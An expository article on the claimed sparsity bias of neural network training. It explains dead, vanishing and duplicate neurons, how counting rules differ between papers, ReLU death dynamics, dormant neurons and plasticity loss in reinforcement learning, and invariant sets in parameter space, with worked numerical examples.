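# The sparsity bias of neural network training

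## Neurons, training and what it means to discard a neuron

Sparsity bias is the claimed tendency of gradient-based training to end at a function that a smaller neural network could compute. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, built from simple units called neurons. Engineers choose the number of neurons before training and usually set it high. Nobody knows beforehand how many neurons a task needs, and *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that oversized networks are easier to train. After training, some of the surplus neurons often add nothing useful. Some output zero for every input, some have shrunk to almost nothing, and some repeat what another neuron computes.

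Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, describe sparsity bias as an empirical observation that networks "tend to discard neurons during their training process" and so converge to a function that a smaller architecture could compute. They connect it with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small parts especially suited to the task. They take the observation as given and contribute a geometric explanation, based on the shape of the set of functions that a network can compute. How well the observation holds depends a good deal on what counts as discarding a neuron.

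### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias, which has nothing to do with the "bias" in sparsity bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of the previous layer, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. A neuron's incoming weights are w₁ to w_d, together with b. Its outgoing weights are the numbers by which the next layer multiplies its output. If we write a layer's incoming weights as a matrix with one row per neuron, removing a neuron means deleting its row from that matrix and its column from the next layer's matrix. The result is an ordinary, smaller network, which, as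 Hoefler and colleagues point out, runs efficiently on the same hardware.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide each filter, a small set of weights, across the whole picture. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) treat each filter as one neuron, which gives 3,904 neurons in the convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network.

The two activation functions that matter most here are ReLU and GELU. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It looks like a smoothed ReLU, but it approaches zero for large negative inputs without reaching it. GELU(−1) is about −0.16 and GELU(−3) is about −0.004. Both functions equal zero at zero, so a neuron whose incoming weights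 are all zero outputs zero under either. Only ReLU has a whole range of inputs where the output and slope are exactly zero. For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), which is not true of GELU.

Many image networks add a step between the sum and the activation function. Batch normalization takes the neuron's pre-activations z over the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation s (with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero), and then applies a scale γ and an offset β, both of which training adjusts:

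ẑ = γ·(z − μ)/s + β

The result has mean β and a spread of about |γ|, whatever the incoming weights. If γ is near zero and β is negative, a ReLU neuron therefore outputs zero on almost every input, even if its incoming weights are large.

### What training does

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little against its gradient: w ← w − η·g, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Computing g over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. The random difference between the batch's gradient and the full one is called gradient noise.

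A simple example is a network with one neuron, one incoming weight w₁, one outgoing weight w₂, no bias and no activation function, so that f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. If it is trained to fit a line of slope s with loss ½(w₁w₂ − s)², the gradient is w₂(w₁w₂ − s) for w₁ and w₁(w₁w₂ − s) for w₂. With s = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradients are −0.75 and −1.5, so one step moves the weights to 1.075 and 0.65 and raises their product from 0.5 to about 0.70. Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both small learns slowly. If the neuron has an activation function, the gradient for its incoming weights is also multiplied by that function's derivative, which is zero for a silent ReLU neuron.

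Practitioners often replace plain SGD with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as fast as weights with large ones.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, which shrinks it towards zero unless the gradient counteracts this. L2 regularization adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The two are equivalent under plain SGD but not under Adam, because Adam's division rescales the pull from L2 regularization but not the pull from weight decay. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that regularization through the loss removed more neurons than weight decay of the same strength.

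### Dead, vanishing and duplicate neurons

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set at some moment, and dead if it becomes inactive and remains so. The distinction matters because an inactive neuron can become active again at a later training step, as *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates with a ReLU neuron in a toy network. In a wider network, other neurons in the same layer may still pass gradients back, so the earlier layers keep changing, and this can alter an inactive neuron's inputs enough to reactivate it. A single count at the end of training can therefore show that neurons are inactive, but establishing that they are dead requires either repeated counts or an argument that nothing can reactivate them.

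A vanishing neuron is one whose incoming and outgoing weights have all shrunk to about zero. Shahverdi and colleagues call a setting of the weights a subnetwork if some neurons have zero outgoing weights, and a strict subnetwork if those neurons' incoming weights are zero too. Zero outgoing weights are enough to remove a neuron from the function the network computes. But if the neuron still fires, its outgoing weights generally still have a gradient, so the next training step can bring it back into use. If its incoming weights are also zero and the activation function is zero at zero, its weights all have zero gradient.

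Two neurons are duplicates if they are in the same layer and compute the same function up to scale. Suppose neuron B always outputs twice what neuron A outputs, and the next layer multiplies A's output by a and B's by b. Their combined contribution is (a + 2b) times A's output, so A alone can replace both if its outgoing weight is changed to a + 2b. Both neurons contribute to the network's output, so removing one without adjusting the other would change the function the network computes.

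The effective width of a layer is the number of neurons left after removing dead and vanishing neurons and merging duplicates.

### Five neurons on a line

An example layer has five ReLU neurons and one input x, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the training data. Neuron D's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and each of the other neurons has an outgoing weight of 1.

| Neuron | Fires when | Largest output | Average output | Status |
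| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: ReLU(x − 0.5) | x > 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | in use |
| B: ReLU(2x − 1) | x > 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | duplicate of A |
| C: ReLU(−x − 1) | never on these data | 0 | 0 | dead |
| D: all weights zero | never | 0 | 0 | vanishing |
| E: ReLU(x − 0.99) | x > 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | in use, barely |

The nominal width is five, but the effective width is two. Only three neurons fire (A, B and E), and two of them compute the same function up to scale, because ReLU(2x − 1) is twice ReLU(x − 0.5).

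C and D both output zero on all the data, but D would output zero on any input, while C would output 1 at x = −2. C is dead only because the data never go below −1. It will stay dead as long as the data don't change, because its gradient is zero on every example and its input comes directly from the data. Weight decay would shrink it in place until it became a vanishing neuron like D.

Whether neuron E is recorded as dead can depend on the sample. If we draw 100 inputs at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) that none is above 0.99, and we will record E as dead. With 512 inputs, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used 512 training examples to check for death in their smaller experiments and 2,048 on ImageNet, a large image collection, and found that these samples were an adequate substitute for the full training set. That is reasonable for image filters,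 which tend to fire on many pictures or on none.

Dead neurons are harder to identify in language models because some patterns in text are very rare. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted a neuron as dead if it never fired across a sample of more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but noted that such neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity using many rarely active units. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens to decide which units are dead, and warns that counts from a single batch are noisy because they often include working units that rarely fire. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*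 (2026) uses the most careful label, calling a neuron "dead on" a stated sample.

### How the threshold changes the count

Checking for exact zeros is convenient with ReLU but nearly useless with GELU, which almost never outputs exactly zero. Researchers therefore set thresholds, but different thresholds are not interchangeable.

For activation functions other than ReLU, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a neuron inactive if its output stays below a small number ε in absolute value. They set ε to 0.01 when counting inactive neurons in ResNet-18. Neuron E reaches 0.01 only at x = 1, so this rule would discard it on almost any sample. But multiplying E's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten would make E easily exceed the threshold without changing the network's function. E's effect on the result depends on both its incoming and outgoing weights. With its current incoming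 weights, E adds at most 0.01 to the result if its outgoing weight is 1, and up to 10 if that weight is 1,000.

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each neuron by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer. They call a neuron dormant if its score is at most τ, and use τ values of 0, 0.025 and 0.1. In the five-neuron layer, the scores are about 1.67 for A, 3.33 for B, zero for C and D, and 0.0007 for E. Two neurons are therefore dormant at τ = 0, and three are dormant at τ = 0.025 or 0.1.

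Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, measure weights instead of outputs. They treat a neuron as vanishing if the norms (lengths) of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors are under 10% of the largest norm in the layer, merge neurons whose weights differ by no more than about 10% of their norms, and report the number of independent neurons left. Among published measures, this comes closest to effective width. Applied to the five ReLU neurons, it would remove only D. C is dead but has ordinary weights. A and B are duplicates, but B's incoming weights are twice A's, so they are too far apart to merge; by this distance, A is nearer to E than to B. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on image networks by using GELU, which they chose because ReLU has an additional symmetry.

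| Counting rule | Neurons it removes | Neurons left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero output for every x from 0 to 1 | C, D | A, B, E |
| Sokar and colleagues, τ = 0.025 | C, D, E | A, B |
| Chen and colleagues, 10% rules | D | A, B, C, E |
| Effective width | C, D, and B merged into A | A, E |

Two of these rules give the same count, two, but keep different neurons. It is therefore risky to compare percentages of "unused neurons" across papers without checking which rule each paper used.

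Small output is also an unreliable sign of whether a neuron can still learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in newer architectures the size of a neuron's activation often doesn't reflect its learning potential. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) accordingly define a component as dead if it persistently receives both little gradient and small updates. They study SwiGLU layers, which are common in language models. Each neuron in these layers multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth activation function, so there is no flat zero region to check. They stress that a neuron can get small updates for long stretches and still contribute to the output, so they follow the pattern across the whole of training.

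### Three neighbouring kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" also describes properties that have little to do with losing neurons.

Weight sparsity is the share of individual weights that are zero. If each of a layer's 100 neurons uses a different one of 100 inputs, 99% of the layer's incoming weights are zero, yet every neuron is necessary. Hoefler and colleagues note that, in practice, a matrix with scattered zeros keeps its size, and one has to store the positions of the remaining weights.

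Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are zero on a given input, even if they fire on others. In the five-neuron layer, it is 60% at x = 0.7, where A and B fire, and 100% at x = 0.2. It averages about 80% over all inputs. Removing three of the five neurons, leaving the two necessary ones, A and E, lowers this average only slightly, to about 75%.

On the evidence in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022), a ReLU version of T5, a language model from Google, has extremely sparse activations but no dead neurons. Before training, about half of the neurons in a layer were nonzero on a typical token, as one would expect from random weights. After training, about 3% were. Yet every neuron in the first layer fired at least once over 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% of them fired on less than a tenth of the tokens, and the least active fired on around 0.001%, or about four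 tokens. A sample a hundredth of the size would very probably have led to that neuron being counted as dead. The other layers looked similar.

Low rank is the third related property. A weight matrix has low rank if some of its rows are weighted sums of others. Duplicate neurons produce such rows, but the rows can also occur when every neuron is needed. For example, with two inputs, the neurons ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) have incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which form a matrix of rank two. If the inputs take both signs, no two of these neurons can replace the third. In a network without activation functions, the distinction between low rank and having unneeded neurons disappears, because a narrower layer can compute any map of correspondingly lower rank.

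Effective width also misses some redundancy. On inputs from 0 to 1, the neurons ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 3) are always on, so they are straight lines, and x + 3 = 2(x + 2) − (x + 1). None of them is dead, vanishing or a duplicate, yet any two could replace all three on these inputs. Effective width is thus an upper limit on the number of neurons the layer needs, and a smaller network could compute the same function even when every neuron appears to be in use.

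### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that networks "tend to discard neurons during training" has at least three parts, each needing more evidence than the one before: trained networks contain unused neurons, training made them unused, and training favours such outcomes over equally good solutions that use every neuron.

Whether a trained network contains unused neurons can be checked by counting them, using a stated data set and threshold. The answer can differ between networks, as T5 suggests.

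To show that training caused the loss of neurons, one has to know how many were unused at the start. Random initial weights already silence some ReLU neurons, which *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) calls "born dead". Training also does not always silence more neurons. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, the share of dormant neurons fell during training. It rose only when they kept reshuffling the labels, which imitates the moving targets of reinforcement learning. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used the same images, but with ResNet-18 and the looser threshold of 0.01, and saw a sudden early increase in inactive neurons, hardly any of which recovered. The two experiments differ in too many respects to say which difference explains the opposite results.

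Showing that training is biased towards smaller networks requires a comparison with the alternatives, because unused neurons would be unremarkable if every good solution had them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes such a comparison on a toy task, addition modulo 31 (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 31). It tests a reference learning rule and one that equalizes the neurons, and estimates how many neurons take part from how evenly they contribute. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the effective count ended at 332 with the reference rule and 2,046 with the equalizing rule. Test accuracy was at least 0.96 throughout. Training can therefore reach accurate solutions that use nearly the whole layer, but the reference rule led to solutions that use far fewer neurons.

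This supports some kind of preference, but not clearly one for the smallest network that works. A neuron that contributes little to an evenness measure cannot necessarily be removed, so 332 is not an effective width in the strict sense. In a layer of 32 neurons, the reference rule had an effective count of 30, again with accuracy of at least 0.96. With 2,048 neurons, it used a much smaller share of the layer but spread the task over about eleven times as many neurons as had been enough in the smaller layer.

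## How ReLU neurons die during training

Death is the simplest way for a network to lose a neuron, and it follows directly from the flat half of the ReLU. For one training example, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weight wᵢ is

∂L/∂wᵢ = δ · σ′(z) · xᵢ

where L is the loss, xᵢ is the input on that connection, z is the pre-activation, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. If z is negative, σ′(z) is zero, so the incoming weights get no gradient from that example. The outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient has the neuron's output as a factor. If z is negative on every training example, no batch can produce a gradient for any of the neuron's weights. Adam and SGD with momentum both step along a running average of recent gradients, so under them the weights drift a little further before they stop.

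### What can revive a dead neuron

The loss no longer changes a dead ReLU's own weights. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) concludes that the neuron can recover only if the distribution of its inputs changes. On a fixed data set, that can happen only above the first layer, while the layers below are still training.

Batch normalization can also cause neurons to die. With a scale γ of 0.1 and an offset β of −0.5, a neuron fires only if its pre-activation is more than five standard deviations above the batch mean. The mean and standard deviation vary from batch to batch, so an example that leaves the neuron off in one batch may turn it on in another.

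Weight decay usually doesn't revive a dead neuron, because it shrinks the incoming weights and the bias in the same proportion, which leaves the sign of z unchanged. If the decay isn't applied to the bias and the bias is positive, the neuron can eventually become active again. Other penalties on the weights can be more effective. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses one that pushes the weight vectors in a layer towards right angles with each other. As the live neurons' vectors turn, the penalty turns the dead ones too, and some may start firing again, though this isn't guaranteed.

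Sparse autoencoders allow a fairly clean test because the language model that supplies their inputs stays fixed. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two groups of units that never contribute. Units in the first group have negative pre-activations on all the data. Units in the second would fire, but they are never among the k most active units, which are the only ones the autoencoder keeps for each input. With the bias held fixed during training, the second group revived almost as usual, within about 200,000 steps, because competing units grew weaker. The units with negative pre-activations never revived.

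### One step across the boundary

The one-neuron example shows how a neuron gets into this state. With a ReLU in the middle, the network becomes f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x). If the input is always 1, the loss and gradients are the same as without the ReLU as long as w₁ is positive.

If the target slope is 2 and training starts from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the product w₁w₂ is 3, which is too large by 1, and the gradients are 3 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step leads to 0.7 and 2.9, whose product is 2.03, close to the target. With a learning rate of 0.4, the step leads to −0.2 and 2.6. The neuron is now off, so its output is zero, and the loss has risen from 0.5 to 2. Without the ReLU, the next step would bring w₁ back to about 2.4, but the ReLU makes both gradients zero, so training stops. Hofmann (2026) calls this an absorbing state in *The Map Behind the Flow*, a study of gradient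 descent with finite step sizes. From this starting point, any learning rate above 1/3 kills the neuron in one step.

A neuron can die even without a large step if its outgoing weight starts with the wrong sign. With w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −1, the output is −0.2 when it should be 2, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to lower the neuron's activation. The gradient for w₁ is 2.2, so a learning rate of 0.1 takes w₁ to −0.02 and the neuron dies. Halving the learning rate only delays its death to the second step. This time the loss falls, from 2.42 to 2, but it could have reached zero if the neuron had stayed alive long enough for w₂ to change sign.

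A neuron with many inputs can more easily cross the boundary between on and off. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, points out that Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, but these changes can add up across a neuron's inputs. With 3,136 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step could shift the pre-activation by about 3. Norton considers the experimental evidence for this effect fairly weak and makes a stronger case that the position of the inputs matters. If the inputs form a tight group far from zero, the boundary will usually miss the group, and the neuron will be on for all of them or off for all of them.

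### Deaths in an image network

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam, using several learning rates and activation functions, and saw a sudden early rise in inactive filters. The number then fluctuated slightly before settling. Higher learning rates led to more deaths. Filters also became inactive with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number (0.05 here) instead of replacing them with zero, and with Swish, a smooth function similar to GELU. For these two functions, the count depends on the 0.01 threshold, and a filter below it still gets some gradient.

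Most filters that became inactive stayed inactive. The paper's overall figure is over 90%, but it was over 99% with Adam and about 75% with SGD plus momentum. With momentum, filters revived mainly when the learning rate dropped, and most of them soon died again. The measure can somewhat overstate how many filters stayed inactive, because it divides the overlap between the filters inactive earlier and those inactive now by the size of the smaller group. If 100 filters had once been inactive and only 50 of them still were, the measure would be 100%.

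Removing the dead filters is a better test. In further ResNet-18 runs, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues deleted all dead filters every 1,000 steps, so none could revive. With momentum, the networks ended up sparser than those in which dead filters could revive. Final accuracy barely changed with either optimizer, so the filters that would have revived evidently contributed little to it.

The first experiment probably used weight decay. The appendix on training details gives a constant weight decay of 0.0005 for the ResNet-18 networks, but doesn't name that experiment. If so, the number of neurons that died in the experiment can't show the effect of the loss gradient alone.

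Stronger regularization killed more neurons under both optimizers. This held for L2 and for Lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. Penalizing only the batch normalization scales γ gave the best trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. As γ shrinks, filters with a negative offset β stop activating. Smaller batches also killed more neurons over the same number of training steps.

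Adam killed more filters than SGD with momentum. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect this is because Adam divides its updates by the size of recent gradients. With the averaging constants they quote (0.9 for the gradients and 0.99 for their squares), a single small gradient after a long period of almost none moves a weight by about ten times the learning rate over the following steps, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. The weights of a rarely active neuron could therefore take large, nearly random steps. They didn't test this explanation by varying Adam's settings.

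### Death from noise alone

In a smaller experiment, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues separated the effect of minimizing the loss from the effect of gradient noise, which comes from the random choice of batches. They trained networks with layers of 100, 300 and 10 neurons on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using one image per batch. In one version, they subtracted the full gradient from each batch gradient, so that only the noise moved the weights. About as many neurons died as under ordinary SGD.

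In another version, the random changes came from a normal distribution and affected every neuron, including dead ones. Far fewer dead neurons accumulated, because the noise kept pushing some of them back across the boundary. When the same kind of noise affected only live neurons, deaths rose sharply again.

This is good evidence that the one-way boundary is enough to produce dead neurons. The noise-only updates contain no weight decay, and subtracting the full gradient removes the average push towards a better fit. (Noise whose strength depends on the weights can still favour some regions of weight space over others.) Dufort-Labbé and colleagues illustrate the trap with a weight that starts at w₀, wanders at random and stops for good if it reaches zero. Its chance of still being alive after t steps with learning rate η is

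P(alive) = erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. With w₀ = 1, the chance is 68% when ηt = 1 and 8% when ηt = 100. In this model every weight dies eventually. Real networks don't go that far, because the gradients and their noise fade as the network comes to fit its training data.

### Is death a preference for simplicity?

Neuron deaths don't seem to reflect a preference for simpler functions, because the number of surviving neurons would then depend mainly on the task, and mostly it doesn't. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that wider versions of ResNet-18 lost a larger share of their filters but still had more live ones. The networks were trained on the same images, so training was not cutting each one down to a common minimum size.

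Norton trained agents to play Atari games using networks whose first few layers, the encoder, had random weights that never changed. The next layer had 64 ReLU neurons. In Pong, most of the screen is a bright, constant background, so the inputs to this layer lie far from zero. Their mean is typically about 28 times as far from zero as their spread, compared with 0.9 times for the internal activity of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Between three and six neurons survived training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, between 59 and 63 survived, with the same game and encoders. Norton had earlier concluded that the number of live neurons measures a game's complexity, but withdraws that conclusion. In image classifiers, harder tasks did change the number of survivors, but in no consistent direction. The networks were small, most of the comparisons between agents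 rest on single runs, and shifting the inputs also changed their size.

The learning rate affects which neurons die even when there is nothing to learn. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) analyses a network with 2k hidden ReLU neurons, trained with random labels on inputs that each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The paper proves that, for large k, a learning rate of 1 or more almost certainly kills every hidden neuron. With a learning rate of at most 1/k, each input still activates at least one hidden neuron, and the output neuron shrinks to roughly zero instead. In both cases the output stops depending on the input, which is appropriate when the labels are random.

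There is also a theoretical argument on the other side, based on counting weight settings. In the one-neuron ReLU example, half of all settings have a negative w₁ and compute the zero function, while a slope of exactly 2 requires w₁·w₂ = 2, which is only a curve. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) calculates where a network ends up in the long run if noise of equal strength acts on all its weights and the regularization is vanishingly small. For ReLU networks, the result favours inactive neurons and can reach what the paper calls heat death, in which nearly all the probability falls on networks with almost no output. This preference for simple functions evidently doesn't always favour useful ones. The theory also describes a long-run equilibrium, and in the MNIST experiment, noise that affected all neurons equally killed far fewer of them than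 SGD noise did, so it doesn't explain the early jump in deaths.

### Dormant neurons and the loss of plasticity

Reinforcement learning gives the clearest reasons to regard neuron death as a fault. An agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and it usually computes its training targets partly from its own current estimates, so the targets change as it learns. Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily in DQN, a standard agent for Atari games. The share still rose when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but it fell when the targets were also fixed, which suggests that changing targets are the main cause. Taking more gradient steps per step of play also made more neurons dormant. Replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced dormancy only slightly, so the flat half of ReLU doesn't fully explain it.

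Deleting the dormant neurons didn't reduce the agent's score, but a network with many of them did worse at learning something new. Sokar and colleagues trained such a network and a fresh one to imitate a well-performing agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and accumulated more dormant neurons. The old network may have differed in other ways, such as having larger weights, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause. Their method, ReDo, acts on the dormant neurons directly by periodically giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero, which hardly affects the current output. ReDo improved scores, but recycling the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse, so the choice of neurons mattered.

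Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied much longer sequences of tasks. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning. On a series of two-way image classification tasks, their networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly at first, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, or worse. Another series used MNIST images, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. After 800 tasks, up to 25% of the neurons were dead at a learning rate of 0.01. With Adam, the share of dead neurons rose early and levelled off at about 60%.

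Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny fraction of the least-used neurons fresh random weights throughout training. In a test that kept adding new classes from CIFAR-100, a 100-class image collection, this left almost no dead neurons and eliminated the loss of plasticity. But dead neurons don't fully explain that loss. L2 regularization helped preserve plasticity on scrambled MNIST even though the share of dead neurons kept growing. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, made plasticity worse without producing more dead neurons than ordinary training.

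Later work has weakened the link further. *SingularClip* (2026) treats dormant neurons as one of several mechanisms, along with conflicting gradients from earlier tasks and weights that grow so large that each step has little effect. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* reports that ReDo fails to restore learning in a newer design with normalization and connections that skip layers. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) improved ReDo and a similar method by recycling neurons that meet a different criterion, which it calls stagnation. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with most connections present developed many dormant neurons late in training, while large networks with sparse connections kept their ability to learn, so having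 fewer connections is not harmful in itself.

### The cost on a fixed task

None of this shows that dead neurons harm a network that learns only one task. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Sokar and colleagues' agents played as well without their dormant neurons, and ResNet-18 kept its accuracy when Dufort-Labbé and colleagues deleted dead filters during training. Norton's Pong agents reached expert play with three to eight live neurons out of 64.

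Agents with a random encoder needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero. When the average screen was subtracted from their input, they learned about as fast as agents with a trained encoder did on ordinary screens. The subtraction kept more neurons alive, but this may not explain the faster learning, because centring inputs can speed up learning on its own. In Breakout, another Atari game, Norton kept more neurons alive by dividing the layer's learning rate by 49, and the agents scored lower. The smaller learning rate may itself have slowed their learning, so neither result isolates the effect of neuron deaths.

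Deleting a dead neuron also doesn't show much about whether its death hurt the network, since a neuron that already outputs zero doesn't affect the current output. That requires a comparison with a network in which fewer neurons died. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, on ImageNet with Adam and reached 75.0% accuracy. When they added regularization and noise to encourage deaths and removed the dead filters during training, accuracy was 71.5% with 62% of the neurons gone and 66.3% with 74% gone. Some of that loss may come from the added regularization, but at this level of sparsity the network was also losing neurons it needed.

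## Smaller networks inside the parameter space of larger ones

Neuron death depends on the flat half of the ReLU, which smooth activation functions such as GELU lack. Networks with smooth functions can also lose neurons, and one proposed explanation involves parameter space, which has one axis for every weight in the network. In some parts of this space, a wide network computes exactly the same function as a narrower one, and gradient descent that starts in one of these parts never leaves it.

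### Why a vanished neuron gets no gradient

Suppose a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and the activation function satisfies σ(0) = 0. The neuron's pre-activation z is then zero on every example. Let v₁, v₂, … be its outgoing weights, and let e_k be the rate at which the loss changes with the pre-activation of neuron k in the next layer. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂v_k = e_k · σ(z)

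∂L/∂w_i = (v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + …) · σ′(z) · x_i

The first gradient is zero because σ(z) = σ(0) = 0, and the second is zero because every v is zero. The gradient for the bias is the same as for w_i but without the factor x_i, so it is zero too. (ReLU has no derivative at zero, but any value we assign there gives the same result.) This holds for each example, so no batch can move the neuron's weights.

The neuron also sends nothing forward and passes no gradient back, so every other weight has the same gradient as it would in a network without this neuron. If the smaller network is at a stationary point, the larger one is too. Shahverdi and colleagues describe the larger network's gradient as the smaller network's gradient padded with zeros, so gradient descent follows the same path in both.

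The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), equals 0.5 at zero, so a neuron whose weights are all zero has a constant output, and its outgoing weights usually have a nonzero gradient. For activation functions like this, Shahverdi and colleagues give the unused neuron the same incoming weights as a neuron in use and set only its outgoing weights to zero. At a stationary point of the smaller network, the outgoing weights of both the neuron in use and its copy have zero gradient.

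### Identical neurons and mirrors

Two neurons in a layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights have the same z on every example, so the two formulas above give them the same gradients. Each step moves both by the same amount, so they stay identical. Together they act as one neuron with doubled outgoing weights. This merged neuron's incoming gradient is twice that of each copy, and its outgoing gradient is the same as theirs. If the merged neuron's gradients are zero, so are the copies' gradients.

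This last result also holds when the outgoing weights are unequal. If they are 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 1, the network computes the same function, and a stationary point of the smaller network is still stationary in the larger one. Away from a stationary point, however, the gradient for the second neuron's incoming weights is three times the gradient for the first's, so the next gradient step makes their incoming weights different.

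Chen and colleagues call a set of weight settings invariant if SGD never leaves it once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size and choice of examples. They trace both kinds of invariant set to reflections. Swapping two neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's function, and the settings at which the two neurons are identical form a mirror in parameter space. The loss is the same at a point and at its reflection, so on the mirror its slope must be the same towards either side. This is possible only if the slope is zero in both directions, so the gradient always points along the mirror.

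For a vanishing neuron, the reflection reverses the signs of all the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. With tanh, which satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), the two reversals cancel and the function stays the same. With GELU, they cancel only approximately and only near zero, but Chen and colleagues prove that this is enough.

A fully connected network with m layers of weights and k neurons in each of its m − 1 hidden layers has (m − 1)·k invariant sets in which a neuron vanishes and (m − 1)·k(k − 1)/2 in which two neurons in the same layer are identical. With three layers of weights and 100 neurons per hidden layer, there are 200 sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. Where these sets intersect, the network has several fewer neurons.

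*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves a result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If no two neurons are identical at the start, none become identical in finite time, although two may approach each other forever. Random initial weights practically never lie exactly on a mirror. Invariance can thus explain why a network that has lost a neuron doesn't get it back, but something else must explain how the network lost it.

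### The saddle at the origin

The one-neuron example, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x with loss ½(w₁w₂ − s)², shows what can happen near such a set. The loss's derivative with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor, so the origin, where both weights are zero, is a stationary point for every target slope s. To see what kind, we need the second derivatives, which are w₂² for w₁, w₁² for w₂, and 2w₁w₂ − s for the mixed derivative. At the origin these are 0, 0 and −s.

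The two principal curvatures are therefore +s and −s. If s is positive, the origin is a saddle, because the loss falls when both weights move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions. With s = 2, the loss is 2 at the origin, about 1.98 at (0.1, 0.1), and about 2.02 at (0.1, −0.1).

Training is slow near the saddle, but it does escape. With a learning rate of 0.1, two equal small weights grow by about 20% per step, so they need about 25 steps to get from 0.001 to 0.1 and about 63 steps from 0.000001. Only weights that start exactly opposite each other, such as 0.1 and −0.1, keep shrinking towards the origin, and any imbalance eventually turns them away.

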